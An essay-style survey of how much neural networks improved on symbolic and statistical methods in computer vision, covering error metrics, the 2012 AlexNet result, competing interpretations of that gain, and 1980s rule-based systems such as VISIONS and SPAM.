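# Neural networks against symbolic AI and statistical methods in vision: how large the gain was

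## Symbolic AI, neural networks and the statistical methods between them

Computer vision and speech recognition are branches of artificial intelligence that turn photographs and sound recordings into labels, such as "cat", "seven" or a string of words. Researchers have tried three broad approaches. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules, models and symbols that people write. In statistical methods, engineers choose which measurements of the image or sound to use, then fit a general-purpose formula to examples. Connectionism, the approach of artificial neural networks, builds a recogniser from many simple units and learns the strengths of the connections between them. In both fields, statistical methods replaced hand-written rules, and neural networks then began to replace statistical methods from about 2009 in speech and 2012 in photographs.

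The methods that neural networks displaced in vision around 2012 were mostly learning methods themselves. The networks' gain over symbolic AI looks enormous. How much they improved on the earlier learning methods is a narrower question, and easier to answer, because researchers often evaluated both on the same tests.

### Why written rules fail on pixels and sound

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. Even a small image of 200 by 200 pixels, each with a brightness for red, green and blue, takes 120,000 numbers (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021, *Dive into Deep Learning*). Sound arrives as roughly 44,000 measurements of the wave's amplitude every second. In the same textbook, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues invite readers to write a rule that decides whether such a recording contains the word "Alexa", and admit that they could not write one either. People recognise the word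 without effort, but they cannot describe how to do so in terms of the numbers.

The numbers also change when the object stays the same. If a cat moves slightly to the left, the values along its outline change, and if the lamp is dimmed, nearly every value in the picture changes. A different pitch or accent has the same effect on a spoken word. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three leading developers of neural networks, give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds may match almost everywhere. A good recogniser has to ignore the large differences in the first pair and react to the small ones in the second. Vision and speech are "messy" in this sense, which is why a rule that fits one picture often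 fails on the next.

### Three ways to recognise a 7

A symbolic program for handwritten digits might contain the rule that a 7 has a roughly level stroke at the top and a longer stroke running down and to the left from its right-hand end. The program first finds strokes among the pixels, then tests the rule. It makes mistakes when a writer puts a bar through the middle of the 7, when the pen skips, or when a 1 has a flag so long that it satisfies the rule for a 7. The programmer can add an exception for each case, but every exception makes the rule accept some other digit. Rules for a cat would mention parts such as pointed ears, four legs and a tail, but a cat curled up asleep shows hardly any of them.

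LeCun, Bottou and colleagues wrote in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998) that speech and handwriting vary so much that an accurate recogniser is "almost impossible to build" entirely by hand, and that the field had known this since its early days. They were promoting neural networks, but their argument supports any method that learns from examples, including competing ones.

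In the statistical approach, engineers write a *feature extractor*, which reduces the image to a shorter list of measurements called *hand-designed features*. A *classifier* then learns from labelled examples how to map these features to the answer. For the 7, an engineer might divide the image into squares and record how strongly the edges in each square run in each of several directions. A typical 7 gives high values for horizontal edges near the top and for slanting edges below, and shifting the digit by a pixel barely changes the list. For the cat, the engineer would use an existing extractor such as SIFT (the scale-invariant feature transform), which describes small patches of an image in a way that tolerates changes of size and angle.

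The simplest classifier multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. This divides the space of possible feature lists with a flat boundary. A *support vector machine*, for years among the strongest classifiers, uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two categories of training examples. With a *kernel*, a formula that measures how similar two examples are, the boundary can also be curved. Speech recognition relied on another statistical tool, the hidden Markov model, which represents a word as a sequence of unseen states and assigns probabilities to the sounds that each state produces.

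A classifier of either sort depends on its input. A flat boundary in the space of raw pixels cannot put two different-looking Samoyeds on one side and the wolf on the other. LeCun and colleagues, in their 2015 review, add that a generic kernel does not generalise well to images far from the training examples. Engineers therefore put most of their work into designing features, and had to repeat it for each new problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, vision researchers believed, with good reason, that a slightly better feature extractor or a slightly larger and cleaner data set improved accuracy more than any new learning algorithm.

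A neural network for the same task takes nearly raw pixels as input and learns the features as well. Each of its layers transforms the output of the one before. After training, units in the first layer typically respond to edges, those in the second to small arrangements of edges, and those in later layers to combinations that correspond to parts of objects. A *convolutional network*, the kind that came to dominate vision, applies the same small filter at every position in the image, because a pattern can appear anywhere in it.

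Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show the difference between designing a feature and learning it. Their image is six pixels high and eight wide, with a black band down the middle. Their hand-designed edge detector is a filter made of the two numbers 1 and −1. It subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from that pixel, so it gives zero where neighbours match, 1 where white turns to black and −1 where black turns to white. They then start again from two random numbers and let a program adjust them little by little, given only the image and the output the filter should produce. After ten rounds, the numbers are 1.05 and −0.92.

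The toy case is easy in one respect, because the filter's correct output is known. In a full-sized network, the only known target is the label "cat" for the final output, with many layers between the filter and that output.

*Backpropagation* gets round this. The network begins with random weights (the connection strengths), takes a labelled image and computes a score for each category. An error function $E$ measures how far the scores are from the right answer. For every weight $w$, the training program computes the derivative $\partial E/\partial w$, which measures how much the error would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial E/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. For weights in the last layer, the derivative follows directly from the error. For earlier layers, the program uses the chain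 rule. If unit $j$ has output $y_j$ and feeds units $k$ in the next layer through weights $w_{jk}$, and $z_k$ is the total input to unit $k$, then $\partial E/\partial y_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\,\partial E/\partial z_k$. The calculation runs backwards from output to input and yields the derivatives for every layer in one sweep. The program repeats this on successive small batches of examples until the average error stops falling. Several groups discovered the method independently in the 1970s and 1980s. By the late 1990s most of the field had set it aside, in part because researchers expected training to get stuck at poor settings of the weights, though this rarely happens with large networks.

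### Where the families overlap

The perceptron, a neural network from 1957, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold, so it is a linear classifier like those described above. In slides for a lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) uses it to illustrate the traditional recipe of hand-crafted features followed by a simple trainable classifier. One of the first neural networks is therefore also a statistical method. The last layer of a modern network is a linear classifier too, and the hidden layers before it bend and stretch the input until a flat boundary can separate the categories. The main difference from a support vector machine on hand-designed features is that the network learns its features.

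Neural networks are statistical learners in a stricter sense too. LeCun and colleagues, in 1998, gave one approximate law for the gap between a learning machine's error on new examples and its error on the examples it trained on:

$$E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{train}} = k\,(h/P)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P$ is the number of training examples, $h$ the capacity of the machine (roughly, how complicated a pattern it can fit), $k$ a constant and $\alpha$ a number between 0.5 and 1. The formula applies to other kinds of learning machine as well as neural networks. At $\alpha = 0.5$, quadrupling the number of examples halves the gap. A machine with a large $h$ needs more examples to keep the gap small, so which of two methods does better can depend on the size of the data set.

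A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions ("Is there ink in the top left corner?") that ends in an answer. It is symbolic in that a person can read it as a set of rules, but it is also statistical, because a program picks the questions by going through labelled examples. Which category it belongs to matters little for measuring the gain from neural networks, since it is a non-neural learner either way and might be the best one available on some task.

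All three families rely on human knowledge. Engineers use what they know about optics and geometry to design features by hand, and the system then learns the rest. A convolutional network's wiring builds in the knowledge that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and LeCun and colleagues conceded in 1998 that no learning technique succeeds without some prior knowledge of the task. In *Looking back, looking ahead*, a column on the quarrel between the symbolic and connectionist schools, Goel writes that connectionists claim an image-recognition network contains no prior knowledge, while symbolicists find plenty in the design of its structure and the choice of its inputs. He thinks the schools' usual names are misleading. In his view, the symbolic school is committed to knowledge and reasoning and uses symbols only as notation, while the connectionist school is committed to learning associations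 from data.

Working systems combined the approaches. In the 1990s, the standard way to read a handwritten word was to propose many possible cuts between letters with hand-made heuristics, score the pieces with a trained recogniser, and keep the best-scoring combination. If replacing the recogniser with a neural network improves such a system, the network accounts for the improvement but not for all of the system's accuracy.

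### Measuring the gain

Researchers compare recognition programs by *error rate*, the share of examples a program gets wrong. They measure it on a *test set* of examples kept out of training, because a program can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

Two error rates are common for photographs. *Top-1 error* allows the program one guess per image. *Top-5 error* allows five, and counts a mistake only if the correct label is missing from all of them. Top-5 error is arguably fairer when a photograph shows several objects but has only one official label, such as a picture of a dog on a sofa labelled "sofa".

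A fall in error can then take the form of *percentage points*, the old rate minus the new one, or of a *relative error reduction*, which divides that difference by the old rate. Suppose that two invented programs sort the same photographs:

| | Old program | New program | Fall in points | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error | 40% | 30% | 10 | 25% |
| Top-5 error | 20% | 12% | 8 | 40% |

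The new program's gain is larger in percentage points when it gets one guess per photograph, but much larger in relative terms when it gets five. It removes a quarter of the mistakes with one guess and two fifths with five, so an accurate report could make the gain look modest or large depending on which figure it used. The gain looks smaller still when measured by successes instead of errors. The share of photographs with the right label among five guesses rises from 80% to 88%, a relative increase of a tenth.

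The absolute and relative measures of a gain differ more when errors are rare. A digit reader whose error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% gains only half a percentage point but makes half as many mistakes. On a test of 10,000 digits, that means 50 mistakes instead of 100, which is unlikely to be luck, but on a test of 1,000 it means 5 instead of 10, which could be.

Relative reduction is usually better for comparing tasks of different difficulty, but it doesn't show the starting error rate. A convolutional network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes this victory as "almost halving the error rate". That phrase doesn't show whether the error began at 50% or at 5%, or how many guesses the rules allowed. None of these measures accounts for time,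 which is needed to judge whether a gain was a *discontinuity*, an abrupt advance far beyond the earlier trend. That depends on how many years of progress at the old pace would have produced the same gain.

### Choosing the baseline

The size of a network's gain can depend more on the method it is compared with than on the measure used. In another invented example, a new network has an error rate of 15% on some task, a symbolic program 60% and an older network 30%. The best alternative, meaning the most accurate method of the same date that is not a neural network, has an error rate of 20%. The new network's relative error reduction is 75% against the symbolic program, 50% against the older network and 25% against the best alternative.

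All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 75% measures the whole gain since people stopped writing rules, and in this example statistical methods had already supplied 40 of the 45 points. The comparison is also somewhat artificial for any recent date. LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that most pattern-recognition systems already combined learning with hand-crafted parts, so a purely symbolic recogniser would have been an unusual entry in a 2012 contest. The 50% includes every change between the two networks, such as larger data sets and faster chips, which Zhang and colleagues consider a key difference between AlexNet and a similar but much smaller network of the 1990s. Only the 25% measures what the network offered somebody choosing a method at the time, and it isolates that gain only if both systems learned from the same examples.

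Even the best alternative to a neural network can be hard to identify. Zhang and colleagues write that from the early 1990s to 2012, other learning methods, including kernel methods, often did better than neural networks. In vision, they add, networks took in nearly raw pixels, whereas no practitioner would have given raw pixels to a traditional classifier. A test that gives both methods raw pixels therefore compares the network with a system nobody would have used. A fairer test gives the traditional classifier the best features available for it. But that test compares whole systems, including their tuning, so some of the difference may come from how much work each team put in.

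## Four views of how large the gain was

Researchers who accept the same error rates still disagree about how much neural networks improved on earlier methods. Some describe a breakthrough that most people in the field refused to expect. Others see a moderate step beyond older learning methods. A third group gives most of the credit to data and computer chips. A fourth doubts that any single figure can settle the question, because the answer depends on what one wants a recogniser to do.

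### A breakthrough the field refused to expect

Early in 2012, months before AlexNet's victory, LeCun wrote to the organisers of CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, to withdraw a paper that its reviewers had scored very low. The paper was about scene parsing, which means labelling every pixel in a photograph with the kind of object it belongs to. LeCun protested that the method used no hand-designed features, beat all published results on three standard data sets and ran much faster than competing methods. He was astonished that the reviewers had treated the lack of hand-designed features as a fault. In February of that year, LeCun and his colleagues (2012) described a method of this kind. Their program divides the picture into a tree of segments, and a convolutional network trained on raw pixels describes the surroundings of each pixel at several scales.

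When LeCun, Hinton and Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, Communications of the ACM recalled that the field had once treated neural networks with "skepticism (if not outright derision)". Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who built AlexNet, describe similar skepticism in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They write that the conference rejected LeCun's paper on the grounds that a neural network gives no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers assumed that nobody would ever solve object recognition just by showing a network pictures and the names of the things in them.

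They reply that a method relying on a programmer's understanding of the task improves only as fast as the programmer can add to it, whereas a general learning procedure can keep improving as data and computing power grow. They conclude that for complicated tasks with many noisy cues, "learning beats programming".

On this view, the field had little reason to be surprised, because the design was old. Bengio and colleagues grant AlexNet a few novelties but call it basically the kind of network that LeCun's group had been developing for many years. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) reports a French vision researcher's account of the workshop where Krizhevsky presented the result. The researcher recalls that Fei-Fei Li, who led the making of ImageNet, asked LeCun whether these models really differed from those he had invented in the 1980s, and that he answered that they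 were exactly the same. Krizhevsky and his co-authors say the networks of the 1980s had disappointed only because they lacked labelled data and computing power.

The best evidence for a large gain may be that the vision community dropped its existing methods for deep networks within a year or two. People seldom abandon tools they have spent a decade refining for a small improvement. By 2015 the networks' error rate had fallen by a further factor of three. If the gain was that large, networks should have beaten carefully tuned rivals by wide margins, on tests that the rivals' builders accepted, and in several tasks within a few years of each other.

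The claim that the field was wrong to doubt neural networks is weaker than the claim that the gain was large. If deep networks needed data and computing power that nobody had in 1995, the people who ignored them in 1995 were right about the networks they could train. Many vision researchers also thought the small data sets on which networks had done well were toys, and they reasonably asked for results on realistic photographs.

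Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group in Switzerland built several earlier contest winners, disputes the history that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton gave in their 2015 review. They wrote that the mainstream largely forsook convolutional networks until the 2012 ImageNet contest. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber calls this misleading because such networks had already won a prominent traffic-sign contest in 2011. If he is right, the gain was less sudden than the review implies, and the field had clearer warning of it.

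### A moderate gain over statistical rivals

Popular histories often tell the story as a contest between two schools. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) follows the "symbolists" and the "connectionists" from the 1950s onwards and presents AlexNet as the connectionists' comeback. But by its account both schools were out of fashion by the 1990s, so the people AlexNet beat in 2012 are very unlikely to have been the symbolists.

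LeCun himself compared deep learning with a different rival. His slides for a 2013 talk, *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning*, set it against the familiar combination of hand-designed features and a trainable classifier, which he dates to the late 1950s. The AlexNet paper's introduction also says that "current approaches to object recognition make essential use of machine learning methods". The runner-up in 2012 averaged several classifiers trained on *Fisher vectors*, long lists of numbers that summarise how an image's local features differ from those of a typical image. So in the slogan about learning beating programming, "programming" describes only the losing system's hand-designed features, not its trained classifiers.

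The researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed says that the researchers who lost to AlexNet "weren't exactly formal logic people". They already used learning, but he says they shared the belief that a designer must understand every feature and be able to explain why it is there, and AlexNet threatened that belief.

A count of publications can easily leave out statistical methods. To compare symbolic AI with connectionism over time, Cardon and colleagues searched a database of scientific papers for terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog" for symbolic AI, and "perceptron", "deep learning" and "convolutional neural network" for connectionism. They found 65,522 symbolic and 106,278 connectionist publications. Neither search included support vector machines or hidden Markov models. Their map of the hundred authors cited most often in papers on artificial intelligence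 even places Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of the support vector machine, alongside Hinton and LeCun. Such charts can show connectionism overtaking symbolic AI, but not how far networks overtook the methods actually in use.

The early gains over statistical methods varied a good deal. By the laureates' own account, the 2009 speech result that revived interest in networks was only slightly better than the previous best. In the ImageNet challenge, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 15.3% against the runner-up's 26.2%. That is 42% fewer mistakes, a large improvement but far from a tenfold one. If this view is right, the move from rules to statistics should have brought a gain at least as large as the move from statistics to networks, and the networks' lead should shrink or disappear on tasks with few training examples.

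One detail in the interview is hard to reconcile with "moderate". The researcher recalls that the three best entries apart from AlexNet were within one percentage point of each other, and that AlexNet was ten points ahead. His numbers are from memory and don't match the runner-up's official score. But if the pattern he recalls is right, AlexNet's lead was many times larger than the differences among those rivals.

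### A gain from data and hardware

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards), makes a broader argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit ever-cheaper computation have beaten methods that build in what people know about a task. He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that can use almost any amount of computation. Building in knowledge brings quick improvement and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge can get in the way of simpler methods that would use the extra computation better.

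Neural networks are only some of Sutton's examples. Chess programs overtook human champions by searching enormous numbers of positions. In the early days of speech recognition, statistical methods based on hidden Markov models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, he writes, researchers once looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or SIFT features, but modern networks have discarded all of these and keep little more than convolution and a few assumptions about which changes leave an object the same. In his view, AlexNet's victory continues a pattern that started long before it, in which a method's use of computation matters more than the tradition it comes from.

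Three researchers at Google, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, had made a similar case for data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), arguing that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. Most of their evidence came from language, where a program can do surprisingly well by counting short word sequences in a huge collection of text. They also cited a vision experiment by James Hays and Alexei Efros, whose program fills a hole in a photograph with a suitable patch from another photograph. The program did badly when it had thousands of photographs to choose from, but the same algorithm did well with millions. Neither example used a neural network. Taken at face value, their argument supports a rival method with enough data as much as it supports a neural network.

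In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker is less confident that the best general method wins. She argues that an idea may succeed over a better one because it happens to suit the hardware and software of its day. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that companies developed for video games, do very fast. Hardware also hurt symbolic AI. According to IEEE Spectrum, the market for expert systems, a form of symbolic AI, collapsed in the late 1980s partly because they needed specialised computers that could not compete with cheap desktop ones.

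The history of speech recognition offers some support for her account. According to the laureates, Tony Robinson and Nelson Morgan had separately shown well before 2009 that neural networks could match the best methods for turning sound into probabilities of speech sounds. Both did so through "heroic efforts" with unusual processors. The idea later succeeded without much change, once there was a chip that a graduate student could buy.

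If the gain came from data and hardware, an older method given more of both should narrow the gap, and a network given less should lead by less or fall behind. The builders of AlexNet would partly agree, since they call Li's data set "the essential missing ingredient" in the epilogue to their reprint. Bengio and colleagues name her labelled images and Krizhevsky's efficient use of GPUs as the keys to the victory.

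Data alone cannot explain why one entry beat another, however, because the contest gave every team the same 1.2 million training photographs. (The Toronto team used a larger collection for part of its winning entry, but its networks reached 16.4% without it.) The data must have helped the network more than the Fisher vectors, partly because of the network itself. Bengio and colleagues point to depth, since a deep network often does better on new examples than a shallow one with the same number of adjustable weights. They also credit the use of *rectified linear units*, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. This simple change made deep networks easy to train, which they call a pleasant surprise.

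### A gain that depends on what one values

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, question whether a method that scored higher is therefore better. One program may win a contest with a small training set and lose to the same rival when the training set is large. The result can also depend on how much computing power is available.

Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision competitions with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but these wins were much less persuasive than the ImageNet contest. Dotan and Milli attribute part of the difference to the size of the data. In 2010 the PASCAL VOC challenge, which was then better established, offered 19,737 images in 20 categories, while ImageNet offered 1,461,406 in 1,000. After 2012, researchers came to believe that they could make progress simply by enlarging data sets and buying more computation.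 The computation behind notable networks had doubled about every two years before then, but afterwards it doubled every 3.4 months, according to OpenAI figures that Dotan and Milli reproduce. The field therefore adopted networks together with the large data sets and heavy computation that favour them.

Philosophers of science have seen the same problem in physics. Newton's early theory of light dealt mainly with refraction and Huygens's with interference, so anyone who treated an experiment on refraction as decisive had already ranked one problem above the other. Dotan and Milli argue that such a ranking has social consequences when people evaluate recognition programs. Tests that reward heavy computation favour large companies and increase energy use, and tests that reward large data sets encourage the collection of personal data. A hospital that needs to check how a program reached its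 answer might reasonably prefer a decision tree, even if it is less accurate.

Dotan and Milli do not dispute the gap measured in 2012, but they do dispute that it shows networks to be better in general. They would expect the ranking to change on small data sets, under a fixed budget of computation, or where people must be able to follow how the program reaches its answers. Two facts count somewhat against any suspicion that the test was rigged. Li's team published ImageNet in 2009, to the scorn of sceptics who saw no use for so many categories, and no deep network entered the contest in 2010 or 2011, its first two years. The other methods had those two years without competition from deep networks and still lost in 2012. A test can still favour one method without anybody intending it.

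A related argument, from researchers who favour explicit models and reasoning, is that the successes with photographs and speech revealed as much about those tasks as about neural networks. To recognise a dog in a hat, these researchers would represent knowledge about dogs and hats and reason with it. A neural network instead learns a function from pixels to a label. Some function can describe any behaviour, but it may be far too large to store or to learn from the available examples. The successes showed that these tasks need only functions of manageable size, and that there was now enough data and computing power to fit them. The ability of networks to represent almost any relationship had already been in textbooks for decades.

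The standard of success changed too, so an error rate that once counted as failure can now count as success. Early work on machine translation aimed at programs that understood a text, partly for government intelligence services, where a mistake could cause a political crisis. People judged these programs by how far they fell short of perfect. Somebody reading a foreign web page today is content with the gist, and judges the translation by how much better it is than nothing. Similarly, a telephone system that mishears a caller can pass the call to a human operator, and a picture search for cats is still useful if it occasionally returns a dog.

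If this view is right, the networks' advantage in practice should be smaller where errors have serious consequences or the input is unusual, such as a picture altered in ways that would not trouble a human viewer. The view explains rather well why imperfect recognisers became successful products. It does not explain why AlexNet beat the Fisher vectors, since both were tested on the same photographs under the same scoring rule, and lenient users would have been just as lenient towards the older method. The boundary between perception and reasoning has also moved. By 2021 the Turing laureates could already point to networks that solved integral and differential equations symbolically.

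### Where the views part

The disagreement about what the networks defeated is the easiest to settle. AlexNet beat another learning method, so people who say that networks defeated symbolic AI in 2012 are confusing the earlier move from symbolic AI to statistical methods with the later move to neural networks. The builders of the networks can still say that they defeated hand-engineering, but then they should not claim the gains that statistical methods had already made.

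Famous cases are a poor guide to how consistent the gap was, because people remember the contest that changed their minds and forget the others. The laureates' account alone includes a slight lead in speech recognition in 2009 and a near-halving of errors on ImageNet's photographs three years later. If most other tests resemble ImageNet, the breakthrough account gains considerable support, but if most resemble the speech test, ImageNet was an exception.

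Nearly everyone accepts that the networks needed large data sets and fast chips. They disagree about whether another learning method would have done about as well with the same resources. An experimenter could test this by training both kinds of system on the same images, first a few thousand and then a million, and by varying the size of the network while the data stay fixed. If the older method did about as well at every size, the result would support Halevy, Norvig and Pereira. If the gap widened as the data grew, the gain would come from the combination of network and data, and dividing the credit between them would make little sense.

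We may never know for sure whether the rivals would have closed the gap in time. Almost every team in the next year's contest used neural networks, so hardly anyone kept improving Fisher vectors with more data and better chips. AI Impacts, a research group that studies abrupt technological change, has instead extrapolated from the rivals' earlier progress on ImageNet, but the contest had run only twice before 2012. The laureates take the switch as an admission that neural networks were better, made by people who had every reason to resist it. To Hooker, it would look more like the usual case in which researchers abandon an idea that doesn't suit the available hardware before anyone finds out how good it could have become.

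## Computer vision by rules and models, and its replacement by statistics

Symbolic AI had dropped out of contention in computer vision well over a decade before 2012, so it was not the rival that neural networks beat that year. In *Knowledge-Directed Vision*, Draper, Hanson and Riseman (1996) described using hand-written knowledge to interpret photographs as an approach "popular in the 1980's", and set out to explain why it had mostly failed. They had spent years building one of the best-known systems of this kind, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the failure.

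The symbolic programs had a harder task than entries in the ImageNet challenge. A knowledge-based program of the 1980s had to name the important objects in a scene, locate each one and work out how they were related, whereas a 2012 contest entry had to label a photograph.

### How three knowledge-based systems worked

ACRONYM, a Stanford program of the late 1970s, started from three-dimensional geometry. The user describes a specific object or a general class of objects to the program (Brooks, 1979, *The ACRONYM Model-Based Vision System*). An airliner, for example, might have a long cylinder for the fuselage and two flat, tapering shapes for the wings. Rules then predict how the object would look from a given range of viewpoints. From above, the fuselage should appear as a long strip with nearly parallel sides, and the wings as two strips leaving it at an angle. Other software reduces the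 photograph to edges and strips, and a matching program searches these for the predicted arrangement. Measurements from the picture then narrow down the model. If the height of the camera is known, the length of the fuselage strip limits the possible length of the aircraft, which may rule out some types of airliner.

The VISIONS system, from the University of Massachusetts, relied on knowledge of typical scenes. *The Schema System* (Draper, Collins and colleagues, 1989) describes its later form. The program first broke a photograph into straight lines and patches of similar colour or texture. A typical outdoor picture could yield over 4,000 lines and 300 patches. Each kind of object had a *schema*, a small program containing all the system's knowledge about recognising that object.

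The schema for the painted line on a road goes through these steps:

1. It collects the long, high-contrast lines in the picture. It drops the horizontal ones and any in the top third, which it assumes to be above the horizon.
2. It extends the remaining lines into chains and looks for two chains that run parallel.
3. It checks whether the strip between them is yellow or white and has little texture.
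4. It looks up the evidence in a hand-written table, which gives one of five grades from "no evidence" to "strong belief". The top grade requires the right position, the right orientation and a matching strip, plus three of four lesser signs, such as being near a road.

The schema then posts its conclusion in a shared memory, where other schemas can use it. If the painted line continues past the patch that the program first took for the road, the road schema extends the road. Finding a road also starts a search for telephone poles beside it. The program needed such context to find telephone wires, which could differ from the sky by fewer than five brightness levels out of 255. Searching the whole picture for such faint pairs of lines would have produced an enormous number of false wires, so the program used the locations of the sky and the poles to decide where to look.

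SPAM, built at Carnegie Mellon University, interpreted aerial photographs of airports with if-then rules. It started with a picture already divided into regions and worked in four phases. The first phase gave each region one or more possible labels based on its own properties, using rules such as "runways are typically 50 to 80 metres wide". The second compared pairs of labels. A possible hangar gained support if there was a possible parking apron nearby, and a possible runway gained support if there were taxiways at right angles to it. The third phase grouped labels that supported one another into areas with a common function, such as a terminal with its car park and access road. The last phase combined these areas into a model of the whole airport and settled conflicts, for instance by measuring a region's height to decide whether it was a taxiway or a hangar.

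Most of SPAM's knowledge concerned relations between objects. *Automatic Knowledge Acquisition for Aerial Image Interpretation* (McKeown and Harvey, 1987) lists 263 rules for checking that labels fit together and 35 for proposing labels.

### What the builders tested

The published tests were tiny by later standards. Those for ACRONYM were preliminary examples on aerial photographs. Such examples can show that a method can work, but not how often it does.

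*Image Interpretation by Distributed Cooperative Processes* (Draper, Brolio and Collins, 1988) reports experiments with VISIONS on nine photographs and presents the results for three. The fuller account a year later covers seven photographs, four of roads around Amherst, Massachusetts, and three of houses. Each photograph took an hour or two of computing, plus the time needed to find the lines and patches. Draper and colleagues report that the program identified most instances of the objects it had schemas for in the road scenes, but they give no error rate. In one picture it missed the left-hand road marking and left a large area blank, mostly a barn, because nobody had written a schema for barns.

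The VISIONS builders defended leaving parts of a scene unlabelled, because they thought it better for a program to recognise that it could not identify something than to apply the wrong label. That preference is reasonable, but the ImageNet challenge gave no credit for it, since a program lost nothing by guessing. Leaving parts unlabelled also makes VISIONS hard to score by later standards, because a program that may decline to answer can have few wrong labels and still miss much of the scene.

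*Rule-Based Interpretation of Aerial Imagery* (McKeown, Harvey and McDermott, 1985), the first full paper on SPAM, gives results for one airport scene. The team later wrote software to compare the program's labels at each phase with those of a human interpreter. But they sometimes gave SPAM regions that a person had outlined by hand. This was a sensible way to test the rules separately from the region-finding software, but it means that for some of SPAM's results, a person had already done one of the hardest parts of seeing.

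None of this is a test in the modern sense, with thousands of unseen pictures and an agreed score. The VISIONS team developed schemas by trying them on sample images, noting the failures and rewriting them. Good results on pictures like those samples are weak evidence that the schemas would work on other kinds of pictures.

### Where the rules broke down

The first weakness was that the software that found lines and regions was unreliable, and every later step depended on it. Region-finding programs did badly on narrow objects such as road markings, and line-finding programs broke curves into fragments. In the house pictures, VISIONS often could not recover when the early software divided up windows and shutters wrongly. Its builders added a way for a schema to create a missing region from the lines around it, which they called "hallucination". This worked for road markings, but somebody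 had to specify when to use it.

Rules also failed when objects varied. The rules in VISIONS described houses as having windows, and windows as having shutters. The first house without shutters forced the system's builders to loosen the description, which made other objects more likely to match it. Changes in viewpoint caused the same problem. A window looks rectangular from the front but becomes an irregular four-sided shape from most other angles, so a rule that accepts windows from every angle also accepts many other shapes.

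Moving to a new kind of scene was harder still. The SPAM team had taken many of its airport rules from books on airport design, but no such books described the layout of suburban housing. When the team extended SPAM to houses, changes to the rules often had unforeseen effects. By then SPAM had over 500 rules, up from about 300 in the 1985 version, according to VisionBib's bibliography page *24.6 CMU MAPS Image Database System*. McKeown and Harvey responded by separating the general machinery from the knowledge about airports and writing a program that compiled descriptions of a new scene into rules. This produced a working system for suburban houses and made rules easier to add, but a person still had to supply the knowledge.

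All this took a lot of labour. The knowledge for VISIONS's road scenes covered fifteen to twenty kinds of object and took one and a half person-months, yet it applied only to scenes from a driver's viewpoint in one part of New England. Sometimes a schema failed because the underlying line or region software was inadequate. The schema's author then had to stop and improve that software, which could be a research project in itself.

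An experiment with SPAM shows why correcting its rules was so difficult. Harvey and Tambe's *Experiments in Knowledge Refinement for a Large Rule-Based System* (1993) describes a version with over 600 rules, which needed between 50,000 and 400,000 rule applications and two to four hours to process a typical scene. When the final answer was wrong, it was extremely hard to tell which rule had caused the error. Harvey and Tambe therefore concentrated on one kind of rule, which tested whether two objects were close enough together to support each other's labels. An expert marked the pairs that should support each other, and a program adjusted the distance limits to match the expert's answers as closely as possible. Harvey and Tambe then ran SPAM again on three datasets.

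The expert's corrections helped less than expected. A brute-force evaluation showed that the distance rules were useful but not very powerful, and that different rules mostly affected the same objects. Improving one rule might therefore barely change the final result.

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a neural network contributes to an error. SPAM had no equivalent calculation, because its rules interacted through long chains of yes-or-no decisions and complicated geometric programs. Harvey and Tambe could tune individual limits to an expert's answers, a simple form of learning from examples, but they had no efficient way to tune the whole system towards correct interpretations.

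### The builders' explanation and their defence

In 1996, Draper and colleagues gave two reasons for the failures. The basic vision software of the 1980s was too immature for such ambitious goals, and nobody had a theory of *control*, the choice of which procedure to run next on a given picture. Programmers made these choices by hand and stopped when performance reached an acceptable level. Systems did well when they had to handle only a few kinds of object whose appearance varied little. As the range of objects and appearances grew, the descriptions became looser and the knowledge harder to manage.

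They thought advances in recovering three-dimensional shape from photographs had largely solved the first problem, and they hoped to solve the second through learning. In one early experiment, a program learned which sequence of procedures would find a rectangular roof in an aerial photograph. They trained it on nine pictures and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each picture had served as the test. It found a correct roof in all ten trials. This was a small test of a narrow task, but it shows that the builders of a leading symbolic system now wanted to replace part of the hand-written knowledge with learning.

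They defended symbols by arguing that a label or an action is not enough. They knew of programs that turned a stream of images directly into actions, including a neural network that steered a vehicle, but objected that many of these built no detailed symbolic description of their surroundings. They believed that many kinds of intelligent behaviour need such a description. They may be right, and the photograph contests did not test this claim. But their argument is about what vision is for, and it gives no reason to expect rules to recognise a house more accurately.

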